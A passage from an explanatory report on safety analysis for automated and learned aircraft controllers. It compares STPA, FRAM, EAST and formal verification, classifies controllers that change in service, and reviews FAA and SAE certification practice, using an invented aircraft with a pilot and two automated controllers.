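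The agreement is only weak evidence that the methods are equally good. The same researchers applied all three, to a scenario they had invented from a press release and a video, and they did not carry out the later steps of STPA. They do make the useful point that STAMP leads directly to safety constraints, whereas FRAM and EAST describe how a system works and leave analysts to decide what to change. For P, R and A, FRAM or EAST would be a good supplement to a list of unsafe combinations, but a poor replacement for it.

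*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) describes a method that concentrates on how AI systems go wrong. Analysts first map the activities of a person and a machine and find each point where one passes something to the other. They then consider possible faults in what the machine sends, such as inaccuracy, bias, or a sharp change after a tiny change in the input, and whether the person will use the output as its designers intended. Finally, they trace the causes and effects of each fault.

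In their invented example, an AI system recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation is too hard to understand in the time available, the controller may accept it blindly or learn to ignore the system. Asking the same questions about A might reveal that a one-foot change in another aircraft's measured height can switch A's command from a climb to a descent. An STPA analyst who treated A as a black box would be less likely to find that cause.

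Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their method is exhaustive or that it replaces established ones. It also has an important gap when an aircraft has several machines. R and A do not send each other anything, so an analyst who examined only what passes between a person and a machine could miss their conflict.

### What a proof covers

Unlike these methods, formal verification can prove mathematically that a model of a system always meets a requirement. NASA's AHMIIAS project trained an agent to learn when a pilot wants warnings. The team wrote requirements for the whole system and for each component, then used a tool called AGREE to prove that the system would meet its requirements if every component met its own. They then translated the agent's rules for use in a model checker, which is software that searches a model's possible states for violations. Neogi and colleagues report that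 the team proved every requirement for an example system that learned the pilot's preferred warning threshold. As described earlier, two requirements failed in a later version when the pilot did not respond.

These proofs work by matching assumptions to guarantees. On the invented aircraft, they might include:

- A guarantees 500 feet of separation, assuming that its traffic data are accurate and that the aircraft carries out its command.
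- The flight control system guarantees that the aircraft carries out A's command, assuming that no other controller sends a conflicting one.

If the model includes R, the proof fails because R can send a conflicting command, and the engineers know they have to change the design. But if they leave R out, nothing in the model violates the assumption, so the proof succeeds even though the real aircraft can still collide.

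Engineers can't rely on verification to show that a system is safe if the model is missing a safety-critical scenario. A team at Iowa State University under Cody Fleming identified this gap and developed STPA+, an adaptation of STPA, to find such omissions before verification begins. It covers incorrectly defined safety constraints, process models without the right limits, and badly designed controllers.

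Analysts can therefore use STPA to decide what the model has to include, and formal verification to check far more cases than they could examine by hand. But a proof is only as reliable as the model. In AHMIIAS, the model included a human, and no proof can guarantee that a real pilot will behave as modelled.

### Controllers that change in service

An analysis made before deployment can remain valid for a learned controller if its developers stop training it before the first flight. A controller that keeps learning is a harder case. Diemert and Weber extend STPA to systems that change their own behaviour, and divide the changes into four types:

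| Type | The change | An example on the invented aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect safety | The cabin heating learns what passengers prefer |
| I | A choice among options that are safe in all conditions | R chooses between two approved cruising speeds |
| II | A choice among known options, each safe only in certain conditions | R hands the route to a simpler backup, which is safe only with enough charge |
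| III | A new option that nobody could show to be safe in advance | A retrains itself on each day's traffic |

Analysis before deployment can be enough for Types 0 and I, provided the analysts also consider faults in the software that makes the changes. For Type II, engineers can analyse the options in advance, but the aircraft has to check the conditions each time. The same approach could cover many changes in team membership, such as P switching R off. Type III requires a safety assessment in service and a safe state to fall back on.

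Part of the original analysis would still hold after a Type III change. If A can still send only climb and descent commands, the list of combinations stays the same, and so do their effects in any given situation. The analysis of causes may no longer hold, because A might now command a climb in encounters where it used to wait.

Diemert and Weber applied their method to a water heater, a network of wireless sensors and an underwater vehicle. For the vehicle, they found 45 unsafe control actions and described 60 loss scenarios. These examples show that the method is usable, but Diemert and Weber did not test whether different analysts would get the same results or whether it works better than plain STPA. They suggest a controlled trial to find out.

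Harel argues more broadly that designers can't foresee every mismatch between a system's mode and its task, so systems should check for mismatches during operation. In a 2001 incident near Kandahar, a GPS unit held the coordinates of a target. After someone replaced its battery, the unit restarted in its ordinary navigation mode and gave its own position instead. Nothing had broken, but the unit's mode no longer matched the task. Harel proposes that the controllers share a record of the current situation, and that the system suspend normal operation if any controller is inconsistent with that record.

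On the invented aircraft, the shared record might change to "avoiding traffic" when A starts to climb. R would then have to hold its descent, which would prevent the conflict. But the Kandahar example doesn't show that such a check is necessary, because an analyst using plain STPA could have asked what the unit would display after a restart.

Harel acknowledges that these checks add delay, make components more dependent on each other and are harder to verify. They also don't solve the problem of faulty sensors or software errors, and they still need testing. An aircraft also can't stop while its controllers reach agreement. If A waited 3 seconds for R and P to confirm the new situation, a climb at 1,500 feet per minute would provide 75 feet less separation. A false record could mislead all three controllers at once.

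Engineers still need a good analysis beforehand, even when they check the system in service. Diemert and Weber note that the earlier methods of this kind build on fault trees or similar analyses from the design stage. A cause missed then could easily be missing from the later check. A run-time assurance filter depends less on a list of known causes, since it can stop a descent towards traffic whatever caused it, but engineers still have to know which limits to enforce. Engineers could also follow Poh's advice to check assumptions in service, for example by recording how often R and A oppose each other.

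### What regulators accept

US rules for large airliners treat equipment failures separately from the crew's use of equipment. Under section 25.1309, designers must limit how often equipment enters states that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and must alert the crew so it can respond. Section 25.1302 covers controls and displays, and includes the requirement for predictable behaviour quoted earlier. These rules and their supporting standards are based on the assumption, described at the start, that the aircraft is the pilot's tool.

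Regulators recognise two standards from the engineering body SAE as a way to comply with section 25.1309. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A covers safety assessment. The assessment includes a functional hazard analysis, in which analysts state how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. For a failure of A, they might write that P will see the traffic and turn away. That response is a safeguard only if P can intervene, and while R is still flying, its commands might oppose P's manoeuvre.

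A separate human factors team normally supplies the pilot responses that a hazard analysis assumes. After the 737 MAX accidents, authorities asked SAE's committees on development and human factors to deal with these assumptions more thoroughly. As of May 2025, an SAE subcommittee was drafting a report on how development and human factors specialists should work together, but the industry had no well-established common practice for checking the assumptions. Neogi and colleagues expect new kinds of pilot-automation team to require more assumptions, with less experience to support them, so developers will need new studies with pilots.

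Developers of learned controllers also have to show that a controller behaves as they intended, find out what else it might do, and record enough data to investigate an accident. Neogi and colleagues cite the FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety, which treats these as research problems, and add that nobody can write a sound standard until that research is done.

Manufacturers may propose other ways to comply with the rules, and a few have succeeded with STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt report that Embraer won acceptance for STPA as an alternative to an aircraft security standard. But in 2024 the FAA had no guidance for companies submitting a safety case based on STPA, and no specific criteria for staff reviewing one.

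Participants in the joint evaluation also described a problem with incentives. A company that uses a stronger method may find new hazards, and reporting them could delay certification, while a competitor that never looked for them would face no questions about them. Regulators may therefore learn little from voluntary use of the method, even if it works well.

FAA staff proposed that a joint team from the agency and industry, with an expert facilitator, apply STPA to a real project and use the results to inform official decisions.
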